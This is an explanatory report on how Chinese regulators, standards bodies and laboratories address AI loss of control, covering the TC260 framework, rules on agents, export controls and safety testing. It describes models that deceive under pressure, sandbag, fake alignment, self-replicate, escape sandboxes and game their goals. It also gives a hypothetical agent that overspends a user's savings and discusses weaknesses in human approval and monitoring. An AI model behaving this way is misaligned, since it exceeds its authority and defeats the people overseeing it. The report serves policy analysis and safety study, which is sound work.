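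The first edition has four principles, on prudence, agile governance, the combination of technical and managerial measures, and cooperation. None of them mentions human control. In 2025 TC260 added a fifth, whose English title in the 2026 edition is "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control".

The 2026 version of this principle closely follows the speech Xi gave in Shanghai two months earlier. TC260 calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning of risks, emergency response, and the prevention of abuse and malicious use, and for AI to always remain under human control. All of these appear in Xi's passage on risk, in nearly the same order. TC260 also says in the preface that it is looking for the right answers to his four "questions of the era". The influence probably ran in both directions, since the committee had made preventing loss of control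 a principle ten months before Xi used the phrase in Shanghai.

The first risk TC260 names under the principle, which Xi did not mention, is agents whose behaviour gets out of control (智能体行为失控). This applies the phrase to something concrete and supports Rebecca Arcesati's cautious reading of Xi, in which 失控 means AI systems going wrong in operation. But the preface refers to a technology that improves itself beyond human foresight, which is more than an operational fault. TC260 evidently has both meanings in mind.

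TC260 also made two smaller changes of wording. In 2024, the first principle included a promise of timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. By 2026, the list also included risks to human survival and development. The general statement before the principles now calls for work on shared guidelines for "catastrophic risks" from AI, which the 2024 statement did not mention. But in both editions, this statement makes innovation and development the first priority.

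### How to grade a system

TC260 wants riskier systems to face stricter safety measures. Since 2025 it has graded risk by three factors: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. Under the second principle of the third edition, regulators and companies are to match their measures to the system's grade. The details are in Appendix 1. According to OhmyNews, there are five grades, and each industry is to have its own detailed rules.

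Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to plan repairs to a city's grid and switch sections of it off and on.

- **Intelligence.** The agent plans tasks of many steps and uses tools without a person directing each one, so it is well above a chatbot that only answers questions.
- **Application.** It works on critical infrastructure, where a mistake can stop trains or cut off a hospital.
- **Scale.** Everybody in the city depends on the result, even though only a few engineers ever use the agent.

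The agent is high on all three factors and would probably belong in one of the top grades. If an office with twenty staff used the same software to book meeting rooms, its intelligence would be the same, but its application and scale would be trivial, so it would get a low grade. The exact grade in each case would depend on the industry's rules. Those rules would have to settle, for example, whether scale means the number of users or the number of people affected, which would make a large difference for the power company.

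TC260 grades individual systems and treats greater intelligence as a reason for more caution, whereas CAICT's ranking compares kinds of risk and puts loss of control low, partly because the technology is immature. TC260's method leaves out probability, which avoids having to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. But it also means that two agents with the same abilities, job and number of users would get the same grade, even if one had a record of ignoring instructions.

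The method also fits released products much better than models in a laboratory. A model in testing has few users and no industry, so two of the three factors would lower its grade. Yet the worst behaviour that TC260 describes in its box, including the break-in to real systems, happened in tests. The first edition partly addressed this problem by proposing that developers register any AI system whose computing and reasoning abilities reach a certain threshold or that is used in certain sectors. Under that rule, a sufficiently powerful model would have to be registered whether or not anyone was using it for anything important.

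Wen Yuheng defends the flexible approach. In the fuller Chinese version of his interview with state television, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), he says that safety and innovation have no fixed point of balance. Requirements should rise if a developer discovers a high risk while innovating, and fall if the risk turns out to be lower. This works as long as somebody discovers the risk before it causes harm. If a model hides its abilities, the requirements might stay low because nobody has detected the risk.

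### The appendix on agents

According to Wen, the most important change for the third edition came in late 2025, when large models moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. TC260 responded with separate entries for agents and robots, and with an appendix on managing agents that runs to about nine pages, by far the longest of the three appendices. The entry on agent risks covers misused identities and permissions, errors in reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Some of these are familiar security problems, but the planning risks include cases where an agent misunderstands what its user intends or an attacker replaces its goal.

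OhmyNews sets out the main steps of the appendix, and the grid agent shows what each would mean in practice.

1. **Identity.** The agent gets its own identity. When it switches off a substation, the log shows that the agent did it, and not the engineer whose account it would otherwise have borrowed.
2. **Least privilege.** It gets only the permissions that its job requires. An agent that repairs the northern half of the grid cannot touch the southern half.
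3. **Human approval.** A person has to approve high-risk operations, such as cutting the power to a hospital.
4. **Retirement.** When the company stops using the agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and clears away any processes still running.

OhmyNews compares this to personnel management, with hiring, delegation, sign-off and retirement, and argues that China now treats agents as members of an organisation rather than tools. The comparison is helpful, but the conclusion goes too far, because someone who believes AI is only a tool could take the same steps. Companies have long given ordinary software its own accounts with limited permissions, and later withdrawn them, without thinking of the software as a colleague.

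They are also among the more convincing measures in the three editions, because they do not depend on knowing the agent's goals. Engineers cannot reliably measure a system's tendency to escape control, but they can limit its access today. The fourth step also partly addresses the old fear of self-replication, since a copy of an agent would need leftover processes and live credentials to keep working.

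Human approval is probably the weakest step. Somebody has to decide which operations are high-risk, and a dangerous plan may consist of many small operations that each look harmless. Approval also tends to become a habit, and an engineer who has approved four hundred sensible requests will not read the next one very carefully, which is a small instance of the passive loss of control. All four steps depend on an owner running the agent on systems the owner controls, so they offer much less protection when somebody downloads an open-weight model and builds an agent without them.

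### Who writes it, and why it does not bind

TC260 issues the framework, but many of the people who write it work elsewhere. For the third edition, TC260 brought together the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, CAC's data and technology centre, and various research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). OhmyNews counts 26 organisations. CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, co-published the second edition, and Sheehan and Singer found that its acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei.

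Involving companies gives the regulator expertise that it may not have in-house, because they know how their models behave. But the companies are also helping to choose measures they may later have to take, and they have an obvious interest in ones they can accept. This doesn't make the framework untrustworthy, but it is best read as what regulators, researchers and companies were able to agree on, which may be less than some of the drafters believe.

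The framework is not binding because TC260 has not issued it as a national standard and no ministry has issued it as a rule. It also contains no penalties. Wen calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to measure companies, and says companies that follow it may win their users' trust. Sheehan and Singer compare it to another guidance document, the AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards institute NIST, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

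They have some evidence for this. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. The first edition had called for visible and hidden labels on AI output, and by October 2025 some labelling standards were in effect. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Labels, however, are an easy case, because the technology exists, the purpose fits CAC's long-standing interest in content, and an inspector can see whether a company has complied. It would be hard to write a comparable standard for a model that might deceive its evaluators. Rules on agents are more likely to come soon, and China has begun drafting a mandatory one, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

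One advantage of keeping the framework non-binding for now is that TC260 can revise it every year, and has. A law written in 2024 would have put loss of control under ethics and asked hospitals to have an emergency plan.

### How experts read it

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the most enthusiastic reading of the second edition. In a commentary on CAC's website, reported by China Daily (2025), he calls it a "major leap" in the logic of governance and identifies the new principle as the significant change from the first edition. In his view, the core aim has changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and the framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

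Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology is a little more restrained. In an explanatory article that Sheehan and Singer cite, he considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates because it brought existential dangers into policy. By these he means the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI whose behaviour becomes uncontrollable.

Hong's claim is easier to defend than Wang's. The subject did enter policy documents in a new way in 2025, although the first edition had already mentioned AI seizing control. Wang's claim that human control became the framework's core aim is much harder to show, since the framework covers nearly thirty risks. Innovation is still the "first priority" in the general statement of the third edition, published a year after Wang wrote. Still, CAC would hardly have put Wang's commentary on its own website if it objected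 to that description of its aims.

Sheehan and Singer see the same changes, but expect the Party's concern with political content to keep driving China's binding rules on AI, as it has so far. They read the attention to weapons, open-source models and loss of control as an attempt to think ahead about large-scale, possibly emerging dangers. They also conclude that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, and take this as a sign that it reflects what Chinese experts really think. TC260 published both of the first two editions with an official English translation, and says it wrote the first to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. But it released the second during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the week after, and the first had already led to domestic standards.

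China's foreign ministry cited the third edition the day after its release, when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, talked about preventing AI from "getting out of control". At home, neither Xinhua's notice nor China National Radio's account of the new edition used the word 失控 ("loss of control"). They wrote about matching measures to risk grades, the duties of companies and AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". A Chinese official who read only these reports might not have learned that TC260 was worried about AI that improves itself.

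Sheehan and Singer's sharpest criticism concerns open-source models. The second edition contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks, including that flaws in a base model spread to everything built on it and that criminals can train malicious versions. The countermeasure was only that developers should do more to assess how such flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer call this "unsatisfying", which seems fair because assessing how a flaw spreads does not stop it. They also describe the grading system as rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic".

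TC260 went further in 2026. According to Wen's interviewer, the third edition strengthens the management of open-source models and specifies forbidden ways of downloading and using them. But the guidance is voluntary, so these prohibitions will not deter criminals. TC260 acknowledges in its own entry on the subject that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that developers cannot repair every copy once people have downloaded it.

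## Which laws, standards and rules are meant to keep AI under human control?

The AI Safety Governance Framework describes models that refuse to shut down, but companies don't have to follow it. China's binding rules on AI mostly cover other matters, above all content. In November 2026 the country still had no national law devoted to AI, according to the business outlet Caixin, and much of the official text that mentioned loss of control was either advice or a draft. Regulators still have real power over companies because they decide which chatbots may launch and which phones may connect to the network. How much power they have over a system that escapes control depends mostly on where it is running at the time.

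### The clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature revised the 2017 Cybersecurity Law for the first time on 28 October 2025 and added an article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. The newsletter AI Safety in China points out that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion and creates no new obligations for developers, so companies cannot be penalised under it.

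Article 20 may still be useful to officials, because a ministry that wants to monitor advanced models can now cite a statute as its reason. But the article does not say what to monitor, so a ministry could satisfy it by counting data leaks.

### Filing before launch, and the delays of 2023

The 2023 interim measures on generative AI affect developers much more. A company that wants to offer the public a service that can influence opinion must first assess the service's safety and file with the CAC. If the company breaks the measures, regulators can punish it under existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws have no applicable penalty, regulators can warn the company, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

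The assessment mostly covers content, but regulators could widen it, as Ng pointed out. They could, for example, add a test for resistance to shutdown. This would probably be the fastest way to get a binding rule on loss of control, since it requires no new law or agency.

In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while CAC finished the measures, and several major products came out after the rules took effect that August. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) treats this as evidence that China can delay deployment when officials think governance has not caught up. It is decent evidence, because companies in a fast-moving and very competitive market waited for a regulator, which many people outside China would have thought unlikely.

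The precedent applies less well to loss of control. The companies knew rules were coming, so they could expect the delay to end, but nobody knows how long it would take to make a deceptive model safe. They also held back only public launches and could keep training and testing. A pause would be more disruptive now, because the government has spent 2026 pushing AI into every industry. It would interrupt hospitals and factories as well as chatbot launches.

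The measures also leave two large gaps. In a *Science* article summarised by AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui, Zhang Linghan and co-authors from companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek explain that Chinese regulation focuses on providers of AI services and exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. These exemptions are good for innovation, as they argue, but a model can escape a test environment long before it becomes a service, and anyone can build a service abroad from weights that a Chinese laboratory has posted online. Zhou, Zhang and their co-authors also want "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, and more openness and evidence from developers about their safety measures.

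### Ethics committees and AI companions

One binding rule applies to research. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued final measures on ethics review, described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they begin, and outside experts must also review certain high-risk projects. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that qualification.

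An ethics committee is the only body on this list that could stop a dangerous experiment before it starts, but it is usually part of the institution that wants to run the experiment. Institutions may hand the review to an outside service centre, and the final measures bar a centre from doing both rounds of review for the same project, which helps a little. How well the reviews work will depend largely on the standards that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to write for assessing risks and for the skills reviewers need. Reviewers trained in patient consent and data privacy might not know what to ask about a model that improves itself.

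The rule on AI companions, issued eight days later and in force since 15 July, requires less human control than its draft did. The draft required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talked of suicide. The final rule only requires the provider to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. According to AI Safety in China, industry would have struggled to meet the original requirement at scale. Such a service would need many people on call around the clock. A human takeover clause for agents would probably meet the same objection, since companies buy agents so that they need fewer people.

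### The mandatory standard on agents

In July 2026 China's standards authority approved a project for a mandatory national standard, "Basic requirements for the security of agent applications". CAC is in charge of the project, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting with the electronics standards institute and CNCERT, the cybersecurity emergency team. According to an industry newspaper's report carried by Xinhua, risk has spread from what AI systems write to what they do, including leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intention. The drafters are to turn broad "red lines" into testable requirements, which would give regulators a legal basis for supervision and for deciding which products may enter the market.

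If they succeed, this will be the most important instrument here, because it would make control of agents mandatory for companies. Channel NewsAsia reports that Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first standard of its kind in the world. But it was still being drafted in late 2026, with no sign of a public draft, and it covers only agents offered to the public. Agents that a bank or a power company builds for its own staff, or that are used inside an AI laboratory, would apparently fall outside it, although they may have access to far more dangerous things than a shopping assistant does.

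Robots are further behind. On 2 December the industry ministry announced that it would consult on nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethical design. According to ITHome, a technology news site, a robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, carry a code that nobody can alter, and have a single button for switching off its emotional mode. (The button for switching off the rest of it presumably belongs to the standards on electrical and mechanical safety.)

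### A regulator's warning and the export controls

On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said that frontier models needed particular vigilance. She cited models that bypass sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them, and models that get round safety limits and attack real production systems. This is one of the plainest official statements on loss of control, and unlike Xi's sentence about forestalling it, hers is hard to read as being about content or chip supplies. The behaviour she described had occurred during testing, which the 2023 measures do not cover.

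Six weeks later, some of the same behaviour appeared in a draft of China's export controls. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, writes that the proposed bans cover AI with high success rates in running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and copying itself. A ministry spokesperson, quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), said the controls should help "ensure that AI remains under human control".

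Other advanced models would need an export licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it met any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train it. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
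- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, which could be performance, safety or simply how much people use it.

These thresholds give Chinese officials a working definition of a frontier model, which they could reuse in a domestic safety rule. But an export ban is an odd way to keep AI under control, because it restricts only which side of a border a dangerous system may be on. A laboratory in Hangzhou could train a model that escapes sandboxes and run it in China without breaking the ban, and a licence requirement would not stop a system that could copy itself to foreign servers. The ban makes more sense as a safeguard against misuse by hostile groups, which was the main focus of the spokesperson's explanation.

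The licences could matter more than the bans, because they would apply to open-weight releases. The ministry promises "automatic" licences for open-source technology, and its spokesperson suggested that a company could report a release and go ahead at once. An automatic licence for goods usually takes ten working days. Colville concludes that the ministries want to monitor releases more than obstruct them, but would gain a way to delay or block them. China has lacked such a tool, because the exemption for open-sourcing leaves CAC with little it can withhold. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports signs that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" for open-weight models.

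In the short run the proposal may have the opposite effect. It does not cover technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk notes gives companies a reason to release their largest models before the rule is final. Comments closed on 15 November. Five days later Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, reported that the catalogue was still a draft. An interim duty to register exports with the commerce ministry was already in force, but it was unclear exactly which technologies or activities it covered.

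### The agent policy of May 2026

In May 2026, CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, which are the closest thing China has to a domestic rule on loss of control. The guidelines identify "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to Channel NewsAsia, they call on developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and to guard against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system weaknesses.

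The word "operational" narrows the subject. It fits an agent that goes wrong while doing its job, which is how Rebecca Arcesati reads Xi's use of 失控, and it does not require considering a machine with goals of its own. This helps engineers, who can build a monitor for deleted files or unexpected payments without first determining the agent's goals. The duty to recover is also sensible, because it provides for failures that get past the other three steps.

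Users should know what an agent decides by itself and should keep the final say. But approving every step takes away much of the time an agent saves, and approving only the result may be too late, because some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read. Applying the principle will require a list of actions that an agent may never take without asking, which companies will want to keep short.

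Channel NewsAsia somewhat overstates the guidelines' force by calling them "rules" that "require" these things, because any penalty has to come from another instrument. Two follow-ups appeared within three days of each other in November.

The weaker one is a voluntary convention that CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and 16 other organisations published on 4 November. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约* (2026) reports that they promise risk assessment, monitoring, limits on behaviour and circuit breakers to stop a technical flaw or an attack from leading an agent to exceed its authority or get out of control. Users are to keep final control over important matters. CAICT describes the convention as carrying out the May policy's call for industry self-discipline, according to ITHome's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》*. The signatories say they will accept supervision by industry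 bodies and the public, so the penalty for a company that breaks its promise is embarrassment.

The industry ministry's notice of 6 November is stricter, although a notice ranks well below a law. It covers phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed, which must pass checks on how the agent uses permissions and carries out tasks as part of testing for a network access permit. ITHome lists several further duties. A manufacturer that upgrades the agent over the air must send the ministry a plan and then a report, and may formally offer the upgrade only after experts have assessed it. App stores must either give developers of unverified agents a deadline to correct the problem or remove the agents. An agent may not access an app unless the app's developer has agreed to let agents use it.

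The notice has force because phone makers need the permit. They can ignore an industry association's wishes, but selling phones that may not connect would put their business at risk. Chinese regulators can move quickly on agents in this way, by attaching new conditions to a permission that companies already need. There are fewer such permissions when the agent runs on a company's own servers.

### OpenClaw

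Chinese authorities responded even faster to the AI agent OpenClaw. The industry ministry issued an early warning about some versions through its vulnerability database on 5 February 2026. CNCERT issued its own warning in mid-March, and the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" a week later. By the spring, CNCERT had separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 had drafted a guide covering use from installation to removal. AI Safety in China reports that the phrase "safe lobster farming manual" passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and that readers forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat.

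A million people looked at the guidance on software permissions, an audience few governments could get. The agencies needed no new powers for it because each was doing its usual work: one tracked software flaws, another handled network emergencies, and the intelligence service looked for threats to the state. The AI Industry Alliance tested the cloud platforms where people run OpenClaw, which was a shrewd choice because a few cloud companies can change settings for many users at once.

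But these measures were warnings, advice, tests and a draft guide. They relied on users and cloud providers wanting to protect themselves, as people generally do when a program might leak their passwords. The danger was also visible and fairly slow to develop. CNCERT issued its main warning more than five weeks after the ministry's first alert, and people were running the software throughout. That is a quick response to an agent that leaks data, but a system that copied itself and resisted removal would not leave time to write guidance.

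### TC260's report, standards and emergency guide

OpenClaw probably hastened the slower work on standards. On 20 March TC260 set up a working group devoted to AI safety, with Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory in the chair. At its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The committee's priorities for 2026, published a few days later, include agent safety, guardrails and the grading of applications, and none is specifically about loss of control. (Concordia AI, whose newsletter is a main source on all this, has since joined the group.)

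TC260 then published a 90-page report on agent security, which sorts risks by four things an agent does: perceiving, planning, remembering and acting. It identifies 11 threats and measures against each. Most are near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next. According to AI Safety in China, two of the measures, "behavioral scope and autonomy constraints" and "system intervention mechanisms", reflect some concern about human control. TC260 proposes eight new standards and wants six of them within one to two years, beginning with a general security framework. The report is not binding and the standards would be voluntary, so it mainly indicates what regulators may ask for later.

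GB/Z 185-2026, a national series of standards on how agents connect to one another, came out in the middle of the year. According to Yicai, a business news outlet, it sets out a system of identity codes, accounts and credentials that should let people trace an action to the agent that took it. The series is guidance, but the November notice tells device makers to refer to it when they give agents their codes, which gives it some force. The industry ministry has also consulted on standards for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, according to DoNews.

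TC260 issued its emergency guide in September 2025, five months after Xi asked for emergency response systems for AI. The guide covers three types of incident, which involve harmful content, data, or cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. Companies grade each incident on a four-level scale, based on the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The highest level includes mass AI disinformation that threatens national security, and the second highest includes large leaks of sensitive personal data. Under the guide, companies should prepare response teams and run drills, monitor their models, suspend or retrain faulty ones, report significant incidents to regulators and review what happened.

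The guide does not mention loss of control, although the committee had made preventing it a principle of its framework a week earlier. *AI Safety in China* argues that the teams and reporting channels could later be used for more extreme risks. This seems right to a point, since a company that has practised shutting down a chatbot will be better at shutting down an agent. But the usual remedies, suspending the service and retraining the model, depend on the system still being on the computers where the company put it.

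### An agent exceeds its authority

Suppose a woman asks the agent on her phone to buy a train ticket for no more than 600 yuan. The train is full, so the agent opens her savings app, moves some money and buys a flight for 1,900 yuan. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it is trying to get her to her destination.

Before the phone went on sale, the company behind the model had to assess it and file with CAC, but that assessment would mostly have concerned the model's output. The industry ministry's device check is more relevant because it covers permissions and how tasks are carried out. It might have caught an agent that ignores a spending limit, if a tester had asked the agent to book a ticket on a sold-out train.

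Under the ministry's notice, the agent should have stopped at the savings app unless the app's developer had agreed to admit agents. If the developer had agreed, under the May policy the manufacturer should still be able to detect and block such a payment, and the user should have the final say. No specific penalty backs this policy. If the manufacturer signed the November convention, it also promised a circuit breaker.

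The rules cover what happens after the purchase less well. The emergency guide does not clearly cover an unwanted flight, which is not harmful content, a data leak or a cyberattack. The guide would apply if a hidden instruction on a travel website had caused the purchase and leaked her bank details. The manufacturer may want to send out a fix quickly, but the notice requires an expert assessment before the manufacturer formally offers an upgrade, so a strict reading could delay the fix.

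Ordinary contract and consumer law governs who has to pay the extra 1,300 yuan. But when agents sign contracts and make transactions by themselves, it is unsettled who is responsible and how to classify an act beyond their authority, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, told a conference, according to an Economic Daily article carried by Xinhua. A draft that the National Data Administration published in late November would let an AI company cite reasonable precautions as grounds for reducing or removing its liability, according to etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service. The draft mainly covers AI output, such as illegal content or breaches of copyright, and may not cover a purchase.

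The table compares the phone, which is the easy case, with an agent that a company runs only for its own staff and with a model that breaks out of a laboratory's test environment and attacks an outside system.

| | Agent on a phone | Agent inside a company | Model in a laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release or use | Filing with CAC; device check for the network permit | Possibly ethics review | Ethics review |
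| During operation | Notice on devices; May policy; voluntary convention | May policy | No specific rule |
| After the incident | Removal from app stores; emergency guide, if the incident fits | Emergency guide, though it is written for service providers | No specific rule |
| Once the mandatory standard exists | Covered | Apparently not covered | Not covered |

General law still applies to the cases in the last two columns. A power company has duties to protect its network, and breaking into someone else's computers is a crime. But criminal liability usually requires a person who intended the act, and in the laboratory case there may not be one. The proposed export ban might stop the laboratory from sending the model abroad, but it would not help the victim of an attack that had already happened. The right-hand column, which describes what Wang Lihong warned about in September, has the fewest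 rules.

### What a national AI law might add

Legal scholars have proposed rules to address loss of control. In spring 2026, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences announced ten changes for version 4.0 of its model law. One would require developers to monitor and assess the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models and take technical measures against catastrophes that could result from loss of control or from failures that spread between systems. These duties would apply throughout a model's life, including in the laboratory, and another change would extend them to agents. According to AI Safety in China, a team at the China University of Political Science and Law published a similar list of topics and added accountability for extreme risks.

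The "AI Basic Law" drafted by scholars at Nanjing University and released on 9 April has 13 pages, against about 30 for each of the other drafts, and leaves the detail to later regulations. It bans certain uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and classes others as high-risk, including AI in critical infrastructure and systems whose capacity for automated decisions or spread across borders could trigger systemic risk. A runaway model could fall into that last category, but only if a court read the wording somewhat broadly. Chen Kun, the lead author, has argued for a separate statute on risk, so he may be leaving the subject to that statute.

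Zhou Hui's "safety valve" would let the State Council suspend dangerous AI during development as well as deployment. It is the only one of these proposals that would clearly let the government stop a training run. Officials can't suspend a run they don't know about, however, so this power would need to be combined with the Academy's monitoring duties. This information gap is wider for open-weight models. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University note that China has no adequate way to assess these models' risks or track how they spread, and propose a permanent centre to do both.

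The government has gone back and forth on whether to have such a law. Its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft "AI Law", but the 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work for AI's "healthy development". Zhang Linghan, quoted in AI Safety in China, called this a change of approach, not a retreat. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Meanwhile, cities and provinces have been writing their own AI regulations, which the official magazine Liaowang described in October as exploratory steps toward more forward-looking national rules on AI safety.

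On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China would speed up basic and comprehensive AI legislation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report on his remarks, mentions safety standards covering a model's whole life and a requirement that developers and operators disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can experiment under supervision. Compulsory incident disclosure would be a real improvement in the laboratory case, because outsiders now mostly learn of an escape when the developer decides to tell them or the victim notices.

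The next day the leaders of the national legislature's standing committee met to choose drafts for its coming session. They considered bills on water, Antarctica, cross-border corruption and public-interest lawsuits, and amendments to 15 other laws, according to Xinhua. The only item on AI was the ratification of a treaty to found an international organisation.

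## How do Chinese institutes and companies test for loss of control, and what have they found?

Chinese institutes test for loss of control indirectly, because a direct test that succeeded would itself be a loss of control. They look for abilities an AI system would need to escape, such as copying itself to another computer, and for behavior that would hide an escape, such as lying to the people in charge. They have found a good deal of dishonesty in leading models and little sign that safety is improving as fast as ability. Most of these results come from research institutes. CAICT, the main state-backed tester, added loss of control to its testing list only in February 2026, and the first results it published that year covered other topics.

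### What the tests look for

The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes some of the most detailed Chinese results. For their February 2026 report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, chose 13 models, eight of them Chinese. The list has no model from DeepSeek, which is a large gap. These are the tests that bear most on control:

| Test | What the testers look for | Why it matters for control |
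|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty under pressure | Statements that contradict what the model itself takes to be true | People cannot correct a system that misleads them about what it is doing |
| Sandbagging | Deliberately poor performance in a test | A dangerous model may look too weak to need safeguards |
| Deceptive alignment | A model that seems to share its developers' goals while pursuing another | It would pass its checks and misbehave later |
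| "Misevolution" | An agent that picks up unsafe habits as it adds to its own memory and tools | The agent in use is no longer the one that passed the test |
| Self-replication | A complete working copy on another machine, made without supervision | Switching off the original no longer solves the problem |

The most worrying result is that models became dishonest when just 1–5% of their training examples were flawed, even on subjects those examples did not cover. That many flawed examples could get in through careless labelling or biased user feedback. The result gives some support to Zeng Yi's claim that machines will learn human misconduct from the text they are trained on. Reducing the share of flawed examples improved honesty only slightly, though Liu and colleagues still consider it a necessary first step.

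An agent can also become less safe after its developer has finished testing it. For example, a customer-service agent might learn that customers rate it highly when it grants refunds without checking, and so stop checking. Liu and colleagues found that agents continued to game their goals and reuse unsafe tools at rates too high to ignore, and that written reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. This is a problem for a regulatory system in which companies mainly assess models before launch. More reassuringly, agents that talked to one another on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

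### Red lines and self-replication

The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI proposed thresholds for judging test results in their 2025 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which appears in AI45Lab's *Publications*, the laboratory's own list of its safety reports. A red line marks unacceptable risk, and a yellow line gives early warning. Under the framework, developers may release a model below the yellow line as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, they should strengthen the safeguards and restrict the model's use. Beyond the red line, they should suspend development or deployment.

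Where a model falls in the framework depends on its abilities, the environment in which people deploy it, and the source of the threat, which for loss of control may be the model itself. A model that can install a copy of itself on another computer poses little danger on a machine with no outside connection, but much more as an agent with the passwords to a company's cloud account. It is also more worrying if it makes copies without being asked, so AI45Lab tests both whether a model can self-replicate and whether it tends to.

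No model crossed a red line in the Shanghai laboratory's first round of tests, published in July 2025. Most stayed in the green zone for self-replication and scheming, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, reached the yellow zone. Seven months earlier, researchers at Fudan University had announced that two open-weight models had crossed the red line on self-replication by copying themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The two findings are compatible if Fudan defined its red line by ability alone, while the Shanghai laboratory also considered how and where that ability could do harm.

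In 2026, Liu and colleagues added a harder scenario in which an agent with limited resources faces repeated threats of termination, and testers watch whether it spreads copies of itself or takes more resources to survive. Models are getting better at the skills this would require. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

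But an escaped copy also needs hardware to run on. Moonshot's Kimi K2, the largest open model on Liu and colleagues' list, has about a trillion parameters, which take up roughly a terabyte at one byte each. It would need a cluster of specialised chips, and somebody would eventually ask who was using them. ByteDance's Seed-OSS has 36 billion parameters and could run on a single good machine, but small models are usually less capable. A test that supplies the second computer therefore leaves out one of the harder steps for the models that would be most dangerous.

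### Is safety keeping up with ability?

Concordia AI has run the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform since 2025. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the platform covers models from 15 leading developers around the world and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each kind of risk, Concordia AI gives a model a capability score, based on tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, and a safety score, based on tests such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. It also gives the model a Risk Index, which is meant to be high when a capable model has weak safeguards.

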